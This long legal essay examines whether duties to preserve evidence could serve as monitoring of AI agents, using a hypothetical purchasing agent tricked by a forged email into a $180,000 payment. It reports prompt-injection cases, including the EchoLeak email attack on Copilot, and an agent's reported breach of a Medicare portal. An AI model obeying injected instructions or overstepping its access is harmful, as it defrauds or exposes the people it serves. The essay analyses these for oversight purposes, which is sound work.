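# Legal duties to preserve evidence and the monitoring of AI agents

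## What an AI agent leaves behind and what preservation law asks for

A company that is in a lawsuit, or should expect one, must keep the relevant evidence. US lawyers call this the duty to preserve. Courts first applied it to paper, and later to email and databases. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York hearing copyright claims against OpenAI applied it to generative AI on a large scale, ordering the company to keep all the ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Lawyers at McGuireWoods, writing on the firm's blog Subject to Inquiry, count the order among the first to treat AI-generated content as evidence that a party must preserve.

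An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a browser, a payment system or another agent. Agents place orders, edit software and move money, often with nobody watching each step, and people who worry about the harm they could do want reliable records of their behaviour. The law of evidence already makes companies keep records, for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Whether it could also serve as a monitoring regime depends on what an agent's work leaves behind and what the law requires a company to do with it. Monitoring here means examining an agent's behaviour during or soon after the event in order to detect and stop harm. The law discussed is mainly US federal law, though the UK and the EU differ on some important points.

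### One payment, step by step

Suppose a distributor of industrial parts uses an AI purchasing agent in its accounts department. The agent runs on a language model that another company, the developer, trained and serves through an API (a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's). The distributor is the deployer because it uses the agent in its own business. On 1 March the agent reads a forged email that seems to come from a regular supplier and gives new bank details. The agent asks a second agent to check the email, gets a reassuring reply, and pays $180,000 into the wrong account. All of this, from the first instruction to the last action, is one run.

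In 2025 security researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses this case, known as EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but outsiders still could not tell why the model had followed the email's instructions, because nobody had published the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts or the model's reasoning.

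The oldest data in the distributor's run are the system instructions, which set out the model's job, what it may spend and which tools it has. The distributor's engineers wrote them, and the software sends them with each request. Engineers usually keep such text with their code, so a copy survives, but a version history is needed to show how the text read on 1 March. The user prompt comes next, when a clerk asks the agent to settle the week's invoices. The distributor's software will have that prompt on file if it stores conversations.

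The agent then searches the mailbox and the supplier database and loads the retrieved documents into the model's context, the text that the model can take into account at one time. The forged email stays in the mailbox until somebody deletes it. It is easier to lose the record of which passages the search returned, in what order, and which of them the software dropped before they reached the model. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026), a tutorial for lawyers who handle electronic evidence, includes an essay about an agent that fetches 400 passages, discards 380 and leaves almost no trace of having done so. In the essay's words, "What is recorded is what somebody decided to record." The publisher offers the essay as a position to argue against, but this part is hard to fault. Engineers decide whether to log every request or one in a hundred, and whether to store a prompt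 or only a hash of it (a short code computed from the text, from which nobody can recover the text). They base those choices on debugging needs and cost, months before any dispute.

Before it acts, the model writes a reasoning trace, text for its own use in which it works out what to do. If the model noticed that the bank details had changed and dismissed the concern, the trace would show that, although a trace does not always match the computation behind an action. The distributor's copy is likely to be incomplete or unreadable. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of the company's technical documentation, no setting returns the raw trace to a customer. The customer gets either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on the newer models. The customer also gets an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which its software sends back at the next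 step so that the model can continue from where it was. OpenAI also withholds the text of the reasoning, and when it stores nothing for a customer, it returns an encrypted version for reuse. The distributor may therefore have the complete reasoning behind the payment on its own disks, in a form that only the developer can read, or its software may have deleted the encrypted field after the run.

The action log records which tool the agent called, with what arguments, what came back and when. For the payment, it holds an amount, an account number, a time and the bank's confirmation. Companies tend to keep this log because accountants and engineers both need it, and the bank has its own copy. But it can lack the facts in dispute. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes of agent logs in general that a tool history may establish that a message went out without establishing which request authorised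 the recipient or which company policy allowed it. The distributor's log will prove that $180,000 left on 1 March, but it may not show who, if anyone, had authority to accept new bank details.

The exchange with the second agent is also a tool call, and the purchasing agent's log can hold the question it sent and the answer it got. Whatever the second agent looked at before answering belongs to a separate run, and if another company operates that agent, the records of that run are on that company's systems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that the memory systems now used for agents may not be good enough to trace an incident across several agents. The purchasing agent's run ends with a line telling the clerk that the invoice is paid, and this final output is the record most likely to survive and probably the least informative.

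Two kinds of data remain, and neither looks like a document. The first is the model version and settings: the exact release, the temperature (how much chance affects each word choice) and the random seed that fixes the chance element. Ezell and colleagues want these in every incident report, because nobody can rerun an incident without them. They take up a few bytes, but a log may record only that "the service" answered, and even with the correct version number, nobody can rerun a model that the developer has since withdrawn. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats this as a central difference from ordinary computer forensics. An investigator can re-examine a preserved hard disk as often as necessary, but a developer may update or retire a model between the incident and the inquiry. A model's output also varies between attempts, so even perfectly preserved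 inputs may not produce the same payment twice.

The other is the model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes for each piece of text it reads or writes. Researchers analyze them to study how models work. Commercial services discard most activations almost immediately, but keep one portion, the key/value tensors, for a while so that the model need not process the same opening text again at every step. Ezell and colleagues list eighteen kinds of information that could help explain an incident, and activations are not among them. They propose instead that investigators in severe cases get access to the same model version, which they could use to reconstruct what happened.

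The developer keeps its own copy of the run for a period that depends on which product the distributor bought. The periods below come from OpenAI's *Your data* and Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the pages that set out each company's terms for business customers.

| Data | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs of ordinary API requests | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse; one main interface also stores responses for at least 30 days unless the customer turns this off | Not kept by default; 30 days for the most capable models |
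| Sessions of agents that the developer hosts | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them |
| Prompts and outputs under zero data retention | Not kept after the request, except by certain features | Not kept after the response, except by certain features; the most capable models need special permission |
| Key/value tensors | Encrypted, for at most 24 hours | In memory until the cache expires |

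Zero data retention is a contract term under which the developer does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after serving them. Under that term, the developer's copy of the purchasing run is gone the same day, 1 March. Under a 30-day retention period, it lasts until 31 March. If the developer hosts the agent, the transcript may still exist years later. Both companies also reserve the right to keep data longer where the law requires it, so a legal duty can override every period in the table if it arises while the data still exists.

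### The duty, the hold and the loss of evidence

The US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure use the term electronically stored information, or ESI, for any digital data that one party can demand from another as evidence. Rule 34 covers data and data compilations "stored in any medium from which information can be obtained". The wording does not distinguish text that a person typed from text that a model generated, but it does require that the data be stored.

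The duty to preserve is the obligation not to lose relevant evidence, including ESI, once a lawsuit is under way or reasonably anticipated. It requires only preservation, and handing evidence over is a later step with its own rules. To carry out the duty, a company issues a legal hold, an internal instruction to stop deleting the material that the duty covers. The distributor's hold would tell the accounts staff not to delete their email, and it would also have to reach the people who run the software. The law firm K&L Gates points out in *Preserving AI Generated ESI in Anticipation of Litigation* (2026) that telling employees not to delete anything achieves little if a vendor's settings keep overwriting the history.

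Spoliation is a party's loss or destruction of evidence that it had a duty to preserve. McGuireWoods lawyers explain that it includes careless failures to keep evidence as well as deliberate destruction. For lost electronically stored information, Rule 37(e) makes the most severe penalties depend on intent.

English law reaches much the same result through practice directions, the detailed rules that supplement its civil procedure code. According to Lewis Silkin's *The duty to preserve documents* (2026), a party must notify relevant employees and former employees in writing and take reasonable steps to stop "agents or third parties" from deleting documents that they hold on its behalf. "Agents" here means people and firms that act for the party, not software agents. Whether the rule makes the distributor answerable for records on a developer's servers depends on whether the developer holds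 them on the distributor's behalf.

### Preserving, retaining, creating and monitoring

Much of the confusion about AI and evidence comes from treating four activities as one. The clearest distinction between the first two, preserving data and retaining it, is in the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which lets police and prosecutors have computer data preserved before somebody deletes it. The treaty's *Explanatory Report* defines preserving data as keeping what "already exists in a stored form" safe from change or loss. Retaining data means keeping what a system is generating now and continuing to do so. The treaty's preservation powers cover only specified data that is already stored, in a specific investigation, for up to 90 days at a time. They do not require a service provider to collect anything, to stop offering services that keep no records, or to build new technical means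 of capturing "ephemeral data" that is on a system too briefly to save.

The treaty concerns criminal investigations, so it does not decide what a party to an American civil suit must keep, but its vocabulary also works well there. When the distributor suspends the automatic deletion of its March logs after the fraud comes to light, it is preserving them. If it already had a policy of keeping all agent logs for a year, whether or not there was a dispute, it was retaining them. If its software had never recorded the arguments of tool calls and an engineer now switches that on, the distributor is creating new records, which will not cover the payment of 1 March. Monitoring would have meant that a person or a program compared the new account number with the old one before the money left, or noticed the mismatch the same afternoon, while the bank might still have been able to recall the payment.

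A court that can order one of the four does not thereby have the power to order the other three, but people who work on these problems routinely treat them as one. K&L Gates advises technical teams to confirm "whether to pause deletion or enable logging", which treats preserving records and creating them as the same kind of step. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* also blurs this distinction when it suggests that organisations may need continuous, real-time monitoring to capture and keep the right evidence. Both may be sensible as practical advice.

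A disagreement between the two leading American developers shows how much retention and monitoring can differ. Anthropic keeps 30 days of data from its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. The reason given in Anthropic's *Covered Models* is that some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests.

Anthropic expected customers to dislike its data retention rule but thought it essential for catching attacks spread over several requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI agrees that monitoring should look for patterns across requests, but proposes to do this without giving its staff access to the content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which the customer's data stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, or in storage to which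 the customer holds the keys. Automated checks look for the patterns, and OpenAI receives only a signal giving the type of risk. Both approaches are designed for monitoring, whereas a legal hold can produce a large store of data that nobody opens.

### The argument in seven premises

There is no standard published statement of the idea that preservation duties could amount to a monitoring regime. The closest published work is The Regulatory Review's *The Procedural Frontier of AI Litigation*, which surveys scholarship on whether courts are becoming regulators of AI in practice through their rulings on discovery and data retention. It covers courts and AI companies in general, so a version of the argument about agents has to be reconstructed. That version needs seven premises.

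1. Agent records count as evidence. The prompts, outputs and logs of the purchasing run are material that a court can expect a party to keep.
2. The duty is in force for most agents most of the time. It already covered the distributor's agent on 1 March, before anyone knew of a fraud.
3. The duty reaches data that nobody was saving. If the distributor's software discarded the tool results or the encrypted reasoning, the law would require it to stop doing so.
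4. The duty binds whoever holds the record, whether that is the distributor, the developer or the operator of the second agent.
5. The penalties for losing evidence change what companies log by default, and they push towards more logging.
6. What companies keep is what an overseer needs: an oversight-grade record, meaning one complete, trustworthy and timely enough to support monitoring and the reconstruction of incidents.
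7. Someone reads the record in time to stop the payment, or at least the next one.

If all seven premises hold, a rule about lawsuits has put autonomous agents under observation without any legislature voting for it. If one fails, the result depends on which one. If the only failure is that nobody reads the records in time, the law still provides a good archive, but investigators can use it to learn how the forged email got through only after the $180,000 is gone. If instead the duty begins only when a particular dispute is foreseeable, the archive covers only agents that have already caused trouble, and contains only what their operators happened to have saved by then.

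The premise about penalties is unusual because it can make up for the failure of another premise in the argument. Even if no court could order the distributor to record its tool calls, fear of having nothing to show a judge might lead it to record them anyway, and the ordinary duty to preserve evidence would then protect those records. The same fear could also lead its lawyers to recommend zero data retention and short deletion periods, on the view that a company cannot be penalized for losing records it never kept.

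## Which agent records must be kept, and from when

The argument requires that, on 1 March, the files the distributor's purchasing agent produced were the sort of material a court can expect a party to keep, and that the duty to keep them had already begun. US courts have largely settled that prompts, outputs and logs qualify, but it is much harder to establish that the duty had begun.

### Prompts, outputs and logs as ordinary evidence

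Before a US civil trial, the parties demand evidence from each other in a stage called discovery, and Rule 34 sets out what they can demand. In 2006, the committee that drafts the rules added the phrase "electronically stored information", which it intended to be broad enough for every existing type of computer data and flexible enough for later ones. Judges have since applied the phrase to generative AI. *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, a July 2026 survey by the law firm Kilpatrick, reports that no court has created a heightened or AI-specific preservation standard for AI material. Courts ask the same questions as they do for email, namely whether the material is relevant and whether the party took reasonable steps to keep it.

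The most detailed rulings on prompts come from an environmental case in Connecticut. The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an advocacy group, sued Shell and its affiliates over a fuel terminal in New Haven. Its expert witness, Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, had to find what mattered in the documents Shell had handed over. According to CLF, her research assistant ran the documents through OpenAI's GPT-4o on a private Microsoft cloud server, using prompts that described what to look for. Oreskes testified that she had used "AI as a sieve". Shell asked for the prompts, and in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered CLF to disclose them.

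The law firm Dechert describes three objections that CLF had raised. First, CLF argued that the prompts were outside the scope of discovery. *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery* (Volokh, 2026) reprints Farrish's reply that "An expert witness's methodology is fair ground for discovery" and that filtering the documents was part of the methodology. Second, CLF relied on an agreement between the parties that exempted expert notes, but Farrish did not find it clear enough to cover AI prompts. Third, CLF said that its expert had used "search terms" and not prompts, but the research assistant had written "prompts" in a sworn declaration.

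CLF took its objections to the district judge. Shell's lawyers responded that "AI is not entitled to any special, unwritten discovery rules," as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can't Delay* (2026). In November 2026 Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order in full. He also added a second legal ground for it, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). Rule 26 requires an expert's report to disclose the basis for her opinions, and Oliver held that prompts used to choose which documents she reads are part of that basis.

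CLF had already told Shell in August 2025 that nobody had stored the experimental prompts, and Minerva26 reports that no complete record of them exists. CLF has until 18 December 2026 to comply. Farrish had allowed CLF to say in sworn responses that nothing was left, if that was the case, but CLF would risk sanctions if the statement turned out to be untrue.

The filtering in Connecticut resembles the retrieval step in the purchasing run. If the choice of documents is part of the basis for an expert's opinion, the choice of emails looks like part of the basis for a payment. But a testifying expert has disclosure duties that an accounts department does not, because the other side needs to cross-examine her on how she reached her view. A supplier who sued the distributor would have to show that the retrieval records were relevant under the ordinary rules. That should not be difficult where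 the whole dispute is about why an agent treated a forged email as genuine, but neither Connecticut judge had to decide that question.

Some prompts are plainly ESI but still don't have to be disclosed to an opponent. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a copyright case, the plaintiffs' lawyers had written ChatGPT prompts to test their legal theories. A federal court in California treated the prompts as opinion work product, which reflects a lawyer's mental impressions and which an opponent can almost never obtain. The protection depends on who wrote the prompt and why. Kilpatrick contrasts *Tremblay* with a 2025 ruling in the New York copyright litigation against OpenAI, where the judge refused to treat a spreadsheet of employees' ChatGPT prompts and outputs as privileged. In-house counsel had supposedly asked for the spreadsheet, but no lawyer had contributed to it and it contained no legal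 advice.

The distributor's prompts come from a clerk and an engineer, so work-product protection is of little use to it. The protection limits what an opponent may see, but it does not permit the owner to delete the material, since a judge may later have to decide whether the protection applies.

### Reasoning traces and messages between agents

No court appears to have decided whether a model's reasoning trace or a message between agents is ESI, and Kilpatrick's survey lists no ruling on either. Judges have begun to rule on other questions about agents. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a trademark case in Kansas, a defendant representing himself had given an OpenAI coding agent access to a folder that held Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had never uploaded anything, because the files stayed on his own drive. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson,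 2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled on 2 December 2026 that the access was enough to violate the order protecting those files. Her ruling concerned what the agent could open, and did not settle whether anyone had to keep a record of what it did there.

Messages between agents are the easier case under the text of Rule 34. The distributor's log records the purchasing agent's question and the second agent's reassuring reply as text, with a time and a sender. The same exchange by email between two clerks would undoubtedly be ESI. Rule 34 does not require a human author, so there is no obvious reason to treat the agents' messages differently.

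Whether a reasoning trace must be kept depends partly on whether anyone can read it. Rule 34 covers data from which information can be obtained directly or, if necessary, after the party holding the data translates it into a usable form. If the distributor stored the summary of the model's reasoning that the developer sent back, that summary is readable text and almost certainly qualifies. The encrypted copy of the full reasoning is a harder case because only the developer can decrypt it. One could argue that the distributor therefore holds no information, or that the data still counts because a court could get the means to decrypt it from the developer. Until a judge decides the question, a company that foresees a dispute is safer keeping the encrypted field, which costs very little to store.

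A reasoning trace does not always match the computation behind the agent's action, so what it proves is open to dispute. That dispute is mostly a matter for trial, because Rule 26 lets a party demand relevant material even if it would not be admissible, and unreliable evidence is routinely discoverable. Still, in *Opinion & Order re NYT ChatExplorer Logs*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) remarked that a party who wants the content of a model's answers is assuming that they are "material, truthful, and reliable to some degree". She did not rule on that assumption, but a company could cite her remark when resisting a demand for reasoning traces.

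The argument on the other side is stronger, at least for the forged email. K&L Gates notes that AI records may reflect decision-making not visible in the final documents, and expects that courts may therefore be more willing to find that losing them caused harm. In the purchasing run, the trace may be the only evidence of whether the model detected the changed account number. A judge would be very unlikely to call that trace irrelevant in a lawsuit over the $180,000.

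### Relevance, proportionality and the logs that the New York Times lost

Rule 26(b)(1) allows discovery of ESI only if it is relevant to a party's claim or defence, not privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case. The duty to preserve has similar limits, and the clearest example with AI records is the opinion in which Wang made her remark about reliability.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles to train language models. Two weeks earlier, it had given its employees access to ChatExplorer, an internal tool that connects to OpenAI's models through the API. The tool's logs contain employees' prompts and the models' responses. The Times's in-house lawyers ordered a legal hold on these logs. The logs were stored in a section with a 90-day retention limit, but the employee responsible for carrying out the hold believed that a one-year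 preservation policy already covered them. About five months of logs were lost, from November 2023 to March 2024. When the Times discovered the mistake, it moved the remaining logs to a section with a 360-day limit and copied them to separate storage with a ten-year limit.

The timing does not excuse the loss. With a 90-day limit, an entry from 1 November 2023 would have lasted until 30 January 2024, so even the oldest of the lost logs should still have existed when the Times filed its complaint. As the plaintiff, the Times could hardly claim that it had not foreseen the lawsuit by then.

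In July 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft asked the court to make the Times hand over all the surviving logs, more than 80,000 entries. OpenAI also asked to question a Times representative under oath for four hours about the missing logs. Wang refused both requests on 19 September 2025.

Most of Wang's opinion is about relevance. The defendants relied on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, and argued that the logs would show how useful the models were to journalists. She answered that fair use depends on what OpenAI did with the Times's articles and on the effect on the market for them. Times employees' use of a chatbot showed neither. The defendants also argued that their product has substantial lawful uses. The relevant evidence for that defence was how other customers used it, because the Times cannot infringe its own copyright, so its employees' use was lawful by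 definition. The 80,000 log entries could at best have confirmed that employees used the models for ordinary work, which nobody disputed.

She then asked whether production would have been proportionate if the logs had been relevant. The defendants said the burden would be minimal because the logs might fit into a spreadsheet of less than two gigabytes. Wang instead considered the time lawyers would need to check each entry for legally privileged material and confidential journalistic sources. At one minute per entry, the review would take about 1,333 hours. Two lawyers each working 60 hours a week would need eleven weeks and, at $750 an hour, would cost about $1 million.

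In one paragraph, the judge concluded that Rule 37(e), the rule on lost electronically stored information, did not apply to the "inadvertent loss" of the logs because they were irrelevant. She cited an earlier decision that requires the complaining party to show that the lost information would have supported its case. She did not decide whether it was reasonable to leave the logs under a 90-day setting.

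This result is discouraging for anyone hoping that preservation law will help with monitoring AI systems. During a major lawsuit about AI, the Times lost five months of its own AI logs after its lawyers had ordered it to keep them, and it suffered no penalty because the lawsuit was about something else. Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting To Define What “AI Discovery” Means* (2025) concludes that companies should keep only the prompts, outputs and minimal logs that relate to the issues in dispute, and that logs covering a whole system are typically out of scope unless they bear directly on the claims. This advice is sensible, but it goes somewhat further than the opinion. Wang decided what the Times had to hand over and whether OpenAI could pursue the loss, but did not say how much the Times should have kept.

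Her calculation covers the cost of reviewing logs before handing them over, whereas keeping two gigabytes costs almost nothing. The committee that revised Rule 37 in 2015 did say that proportionality is a factor in preservation too, and that some preservation efforts can be extremely expensive. But for a company with text logs of modest size, proportionality is a much better reason for refusing to produce them than for having deleted them.

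Relevance can also greatly widen the duty. In the same litigation, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. OpenAI had offered to search for conversations involving the plaintiffs' works and hand over only those. Wang refused the offer, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her refusal, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Logs that reproduce none of the plaintiffs' works are also relevant because they may help OpenAI argue fair use, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains. In March 2026 Wang ordered the production of another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

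The same judge, in the same litigation, found 80,000 logs of one chatbot tool irrelevant and millions of logs of another relevant. The plaintiffs' claims were about what OpenAI's products do for the public. Unremarkable conversations, in large numbers, were evidence of that, but logs of how the Times's staff used the models were not.

Which records the distributor must keep would also depend on the dispute. If the supplier sues over its unpaid invoice, the relevant records would include the run of 1 March, the forged email, the instructions that set the agent's spending powers, and perhaps earlier runs in which a supplier's bank details changed. Hundreds of runs in which the agent ordered bolts would be irrelevant. If the distributor instead sues the company that sold it the agent, claiming that the product cannot recognise forgeries, the agent's general failure rate is at issue and many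 more runs become relevant.

In either case, someone looking for safety problems would choose different records. They would want the record of the run in which the agent nearly paid another forger but stopped at the last step. Nobody lost money in that run, so a lawsuit over it is unlikely, and the distributor may delete the record on schedule unless some other dispute makes it relevant.

### When the duty begins

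The usual starting point on timing is *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employee's discrimination suit against a bank. In a 2003 opinion in that case, known as Zubulake IV, Judge Shira Scheindlin held that a party must suspend routine deletion and put a legal hold in place once it "reasonably anticipates litigation". The duty applies to anyone who expects to be a party, including a company that plans to sue. It covers material that the party knows, or reasonably should know, is relevant, including documents created after the duty begins.

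Scheindlin also found that the bank's duty to preserve evidence began in April 2001, although Laura Zubulake didn't file a charge with the federal agency for employment discrimination until August. Scheindlin chose April because by then almost everyone who worked with Zubulake recognised that she might sue. She added that the duty would not normally have begun if only one or two employees had thought so.

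Rule 37(e) took its present form in 2015. The drafting committee's official note says that the rule "does not attempt to create a new duty to preserve" and rests on the duty that courts had already developed. The rule does not apply to information lost before that duty arose. To decide when it arose, judges should ask how much warning the party had that a lawsuit was probable and that the lost data would matter in it. The committee warned them against hindsight, because it is often unclear at first what a dispute will be about.

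In practice, the sign is usually a specific event. Kilpatrick lists a complaint, a subpoena in someone else's case, a formal investigation order, and the moment a company identifies, or should have identified, a potential claim. Subject to Inquiry adds claim letters, demands and, in some contexts, cease-and-desist letters.

The courts' test requires more than a general expectation of trouble, because a company has to know roughly what a dispute is about before it can tell which records are relevant. A defender of the monitoring argument might argue that a company which lets software spend its money should expect a lawsuit eventually, and therefore has the duty from the first day. A company that runs agents for long enough will probably end up in a dispute over one of them. But on 1 March the distributor knew of no forged email, unpaid supplier or loss, and nothing distinguished that run from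 the others.

Under a 30-day deletion setting, a copy of the reasoning trace is deleted on 31 March. If the distributor first hears of a problem on 25 April, when the supplier complains about its unpaid invoice, the trace has been gone for 25 days. The distributor has broken no rule, and Rule 37(e) does not apply to the loss. But if a clerk notices the wrong account number on 10 March, the distributor has 21 days to stop the deletion.

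| Deletion setting | Trace disappears | Time left if the distributor finds the error on 10 March | Time left if the first complaint comes on 25 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | 1 March | None | None |
| 30 days | 31 March | 21 days | None |
| 90 days | 30 May | 81 days | 35 days |
| One year | 1 March of the next year | 356 days | 310 days |

The discovery on 10 March very likely starts the duty, even though nobody has threatened to sue. The distributor has lost $180,000 and still owes its supplier the same sum. It may want to recover the money from its bank or the company that sold it the agent, and prospective plaintiffs must keep evidence too. A smaller error that the distributor could correct with one phone call might not start the duty.

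The clerk has to tell a manager, the manager has to tell a lawyer, and the lawyer has to find out which system holds the trace and who controls its settings. Twenty-one days is enough only if all this happens quickly. The Times's lawyers ordered a hold on the right logs, but the Times still lost five months of them because one employee was mistaken about a setting.

Acting on 10 March also preserves only the records that still exist. The 30-day setting has already deleted the runs from before 8 February. If the forger tried smaller frauds on the agent in January to see what it would accept, the records of those attempts are gone.

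English law would not improve the distributor's chances much. The Civil Procedure Rules define a document as "anything in which information of any description is recorded". Lewis Silkin reads this as covering prompts, outputs, chat history and system logs where they are relevant, but knows of no English case on preserving such records. The duty arises as soon as litigation is in contemplation. In the Business and Property Courts, which hear larger commercial disputes, Practice Direction 57AD places it on anyone who knows that they are, or may become, a party to proceedings. The American test also covers a party that should have foreseen litigation, so an inattentive company might come under the duty slightly later in London than in New York.

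Practice Direction 57AD is stricter about procedure. Each side must send employees written notice and, when it serves its claim or defence, confirm in writing that it has taken steps to preserve documents. Even so, holds fail in England for much the same reasons as in the United States. In *Provimi France v Stour Bay* (2022), documents were lost under a retention policy because an in-house lawyer unfamiliar with common-law procedure had misunderstood the advice and put no hold in place.

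In both countries, an ordinary company's duty to preserve records begins with a particular dispute. The distributor's agent kept working for the nearly eight weeks between the fraud and the 25 April complaint, and during that time the distributor had no duty to preserve the agent's records.

### Developers that are always in some dispute

The claim that the duty is in force most of the time seems more plausible for the companies that develop the models. OpenAI has been defending copyright suits since 2023, and Wang issued the May 2025 order to keep its output logs in those suits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed in October 2026 that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards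 and privacy policies.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. During such a delay, whether records are preserved depends largely on what the developer itself knows. If the records of that run were under a 30-day setting, they would have been deleted by the end of July unless someone at OpenAI had recognised the breach as a likely source of claims and stopped the deletion. A developer that knows of such a breach can hardly say that an investigation is unforeseeable.

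Each of these matters calls for a hold that also covers relevant records the company creates later. Together, the holds might come close to a permanent duty to preserve. The FTC inquiry is the most promising basis for such a duty because it concerns safeguards. To judge whether a safeguard works, an investigator needs to know how often it fails, which requires examining ordinary runs as well as disasters. The reasoning that made 20 million unremarkable ChatGPT conversations relevant to a copyright defence could make many unremarkable agent runs relevant to a safety investigation. No court has extended the reasoning this way, but the extension would be small.

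In Zubulake IV, a 2003 case against a bank, Judge Scheindlin wrote that a corporation that expects a lawsuit need not keep every email and backup tape. Large corporations are almost always in litigation, and such a rule would cripple them. The same reasoning applies to a developer with a dozen pending cases, which has a limited duty in each case and does not have to keep everything just because there are many of them.

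The 2015 committee note supports this. The committee said that a party required to keep information by a statute, or by an order in a different case, does not necessarily have a duty to keep it for the case at hand. Suppose the developer has the distributor's run of 1 March on its servers and is holding similar data for a copyright suit. If the developer loses the run, the copyright plaintiffs may have a complaint, but the supplier cannot rely on their hold to show that the developer owed the supplier a duty to keep it.

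Overlapping holds cover many records but leave unplanned gaps. A hold covers records related to a dispute, so a developer might have to keep a huge number of chat outputs for copyright plaintiffs while it deletes tool logs that no plaintiff needs. A hold also lasts only as long as the dispute or order behind it. The largest developers probably have some categories of data under a hold at almost any given time, but most companies that deploy agents do not.

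Section 1519 of Title 18 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, makes it a federal crime to destroy or falsify a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation or the proper administration of any matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The section also covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" such a matter, so the investigation need not have begun. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

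Under section 1519, a prosecutor has to prove that the person acted knowingly and meant to impede, obstruct or influence the matter. If the distributor reports the fraud to the FBI and a manager then deletes the action log to hide the fact that he had switched off the approval step, he has probably committed the offence. If the same log disappears because of a 30-day setting that an engineer chose the year before, with no investigation in mind, nobody has. The section does not oblige anyone to keep agent records in general, and it would cover the Medicare breach only if someone destroyed records with a US federal matter in mind, such as the FTC's inquiry.

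Federal prosecutors' interest in agent records now extends beyond deliberate destruction. On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memorandum on how they should assess compliance programmes at companies that "develop, deploy, or use" AI (Department of Justice, 2026). Robinson (2026) reports that, under the memorandum, prosecutors are to ask whether a company can reliably account for what people told the system and what the system did. They should also consider whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation starts.

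These questions come close to what someone overseeing an agent would ask, and they matter to a company that hopes for lenient treatment. But Blanche's memorandum creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular method of record-keeping. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the department also disclaimed any role as a "general regulator" of AI. The memorandum gives zero data retention as an example of a choice that prosecutors should assess for whether it was reasonable given the risks of the use. If companies already had a standing duty to keep their agents' records, prosecutors would have to ask whether zero data retention was lawful.

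## Whether a court can order a log that nobody was keeping

The third premise of the monitoring argument is that the duty to preserve also covers data nobody was saving. Florence-Marie Cooper, a federal district judge in Los Angeles, ruled on this question twice, and her rulings are hard to reconcile. In 2002 she threw out an order that would have made a company collect data on its customers, and in 2007 she upheld one.

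### ReplayTV and software that did not exist

In late 2001 film studios and television networks sued SONICblue, the maker of the ReplayTV 4000. This digital video recorder let owners skip commercials and send recorded programmes to other people over the internet. The plaintiffs wanted evidence of how much copying went on, but SONICblue did not collect it. In April 2002 a magistrate judge ordered the company to start collecting it. According to Government Technology's *Judge Reverses Order for Sonicblue to Track, Share Viewer Data*, SONICblue would have had to write software to monitor every show customers watched, every commercial they skipped and anything they sent to others, and give the results to the plaintiffs.

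SONICblue answered that the software would take four months to develop and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Four technology trade associations filed a brief supporting the company. TWICE, a consumer electronics magazine, quotes their warning against a principle of "judicial intervention in technology design".

Cooper reversed the order at the end of May 2002. According to Mondaq's *Court Reverses Order for ReplayTV to Collect and Turn Over Customer Usage*, she did so because the usage information had never existed and making SONICblue create it would have been contrary to law. The law firm Proskauer quotes the rule she applied, that nobody can compel a party to create "new documents solely for their production". Under that rule, the other side's need for the data and the cost of collecting it are irrelevant.

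If this were the whole of the law, the third premise would fail completely, because a tool log that the distributor's software never wrote does not exist, just as SONICblue's viewing data did not.

### TorrentSpy and a switch that nobody had turned on

TorrentSpy was a search engine for dot-torrent files, small files that let a user's computer find and download a film from other users. Film studios sued its operators in February 2006. To hold them responsible for piracy, the studios had to show that visitors requested files leading to copyrighted films. A log of those requests would have proved it, but TorrentSpy had never kept one.

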